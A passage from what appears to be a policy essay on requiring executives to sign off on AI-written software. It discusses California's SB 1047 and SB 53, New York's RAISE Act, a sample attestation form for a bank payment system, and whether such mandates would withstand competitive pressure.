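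In August, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the perjury clause. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's supporters, writes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amendments were meant to address the concerns of industry, academics and others. They changed "certifications" to "statements" and created no new crimes, although existing law on giving false documents to public agencies would still have applied. Fortune (2024) reported that the penalty for lying to the government became civil. Anthropic had objected in July to broad enforcement before any harm, and the amended bill allowed civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

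The bill that the California Legislature passed later that month still required the executive's signature. It also required the executive to describe how they had verified compliance, including what materials they had reviewed, what testing supported the statement, and which outsiders they had relied on. This description may have been more useful than the threat of perjury. The executive would have had to either read the test results or admit in writing that they had not, and an investigator could have asked about each item.

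The bill had two weaknesses as a form of sign-off. The first statement was due up to 30 days after the model went into use, so an executive could not have stopped a launch by refusing to sign. The main civil penalty also fell on the company rather than the signer, at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation. The bill did bar companies from punishing employees, including corporate officers, for telling the state about violations or serious dangers. That would have protected an executive who reported a danger, but not clearly one who only refused to sign.

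Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California's next law on the subject, Senate Bill 53 of 2025, does not require an executive to sign. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each model they release, but the law sets no particular standards for these documents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The law allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties from developers that do not comply. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. This is closer to the British approach, but the penalties applied to the company.

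### A model attestation

California's requirement to describe the checking could be the basis of a better form. Suppose the bank's payment system has 60,000 lines of code, of which 3,000 decide whether a payment goes out. At 200 lines an hour, the signer can read those 3,000 lines in 15 hours. She might sign the following:

| What the signer states | Could an outsider test it? |
|---|---|
| I approve version 4.2 of the payment system, with the digital fingerprint below, for use until 1 June. | Yes. The fingerprint is a code computed from the program's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. |
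| I read the 3,000 lines that decide whether a payment goes out. I did not read the other 57,000. | Partly. Computer records show which files she opened, but not how carefully she read them. |
| I can explain why those lines are written as they are, and will answer questions about them without help from AI. | Yes, by questioning her. |
| The system is safe only if these assumptions hold: no outage lasts more than 24 hours, and a person reads the nightly comparison of the books. | Partly. An outsider can check each assumption, but cannot be sure the list is complete. |
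| The system passed the attached tests. The AI that wrote the system did not write them. | The results, yes, by running the tests again. Who wrote them is harder to establish. |
| The people named below signed for the other parts, and I compared their assumptions with mine. | Partly, by looking for conflicts that she missed. |
| I know of no serious fault except those listed. | Rarely, unless a message or a colleague shows that she knew. |
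| I was free to refuse, and nobody who was asked before me did. | The refusals, yes, if the bank must record them. Informal pressure is hard to detect. |

The form does not require her to state that the system is safe. No outsider could test a claim that broad, and a court might treat it as an opinion, as one did with AmTrust's certifications.

The list of assumptions is probably the most valuable part. Once the signer has written that no outage may last more than 24 hours, a colleague can look up the bank's longest outage and find that it lasted 30. She can list the limit only if she knows about it, so she has to read the code that matters most. If the code that deletes payment numbers is somewhere in the other 57,000 lines, she may miss it unless the person who signed for that part has listed it.

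The form would not satisfy North Carolina's engineering board, which expects an engineer to be able to reproduce an AI's work without the AI. But it requires more than a list of controls, because the signer must have design understanding of the most dangerous part. The bank would have to decide which part that is, and a regulator should check the choice, since a firm in a hurry has a reason to define that part narrowly.

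### Would a common mandate survive competition?

A mandate would remove the advantage of skipping the reading only if it delayed competitors about equally. A large firm could hire 25 engineers to read 780,000 lines in about four weeks, while a firm with one available engineer would need almost two years. A rule that required someone to read every line would favour big companies, and small ones would have good reason to oppose it. The 15 hours of reading in the model attestation would burden them much less.

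The pressure to weaken a broad mandate would also grow as AI improved. If AI writes a program in 11 days and people need four weeks to read it, reading takes up about 70% of the schedule. If AI could write it in one day, that share would rise above 95%, and executives would see human understanding as almost the only thing delaying their products. Politicians have already given way under less pressure. California dropped its perjury clause before the bill passed, and the British government set out to halve the burden of the senior managers regime.

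Firms may also threaten to move abroad, as Chamber of Progress predicted. Legislators can reduce this risk by applying the rule to any firm that sells its product in their jurisdiction, wherever it writes the code. Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, also covers foreign companies that sell shares to the American public. It has lasted since 2002, perhaps partly because its certifications take up executives' time but don't delay a company's products for months.

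A rule that applied only to sales would miss AI developers' internal use of their own systems. Kierans and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their research, without regulators knowing. A firm could then gain most of its advantage before anyone had to sign. California's 2024 bill addressed this by covering any use beyond training and evaluating the model, but a regulator would have needed a way to discover such use.

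A mandate could also remain in force after people had stopped taking it seriously. Kierans and colleagues describe research which found that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, companies and regulators in Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". Signers under competitive pressure might similarly keep completing the form but read less each year. Yearly inspections of randomly chosen sign-offs would reveal such a decline.
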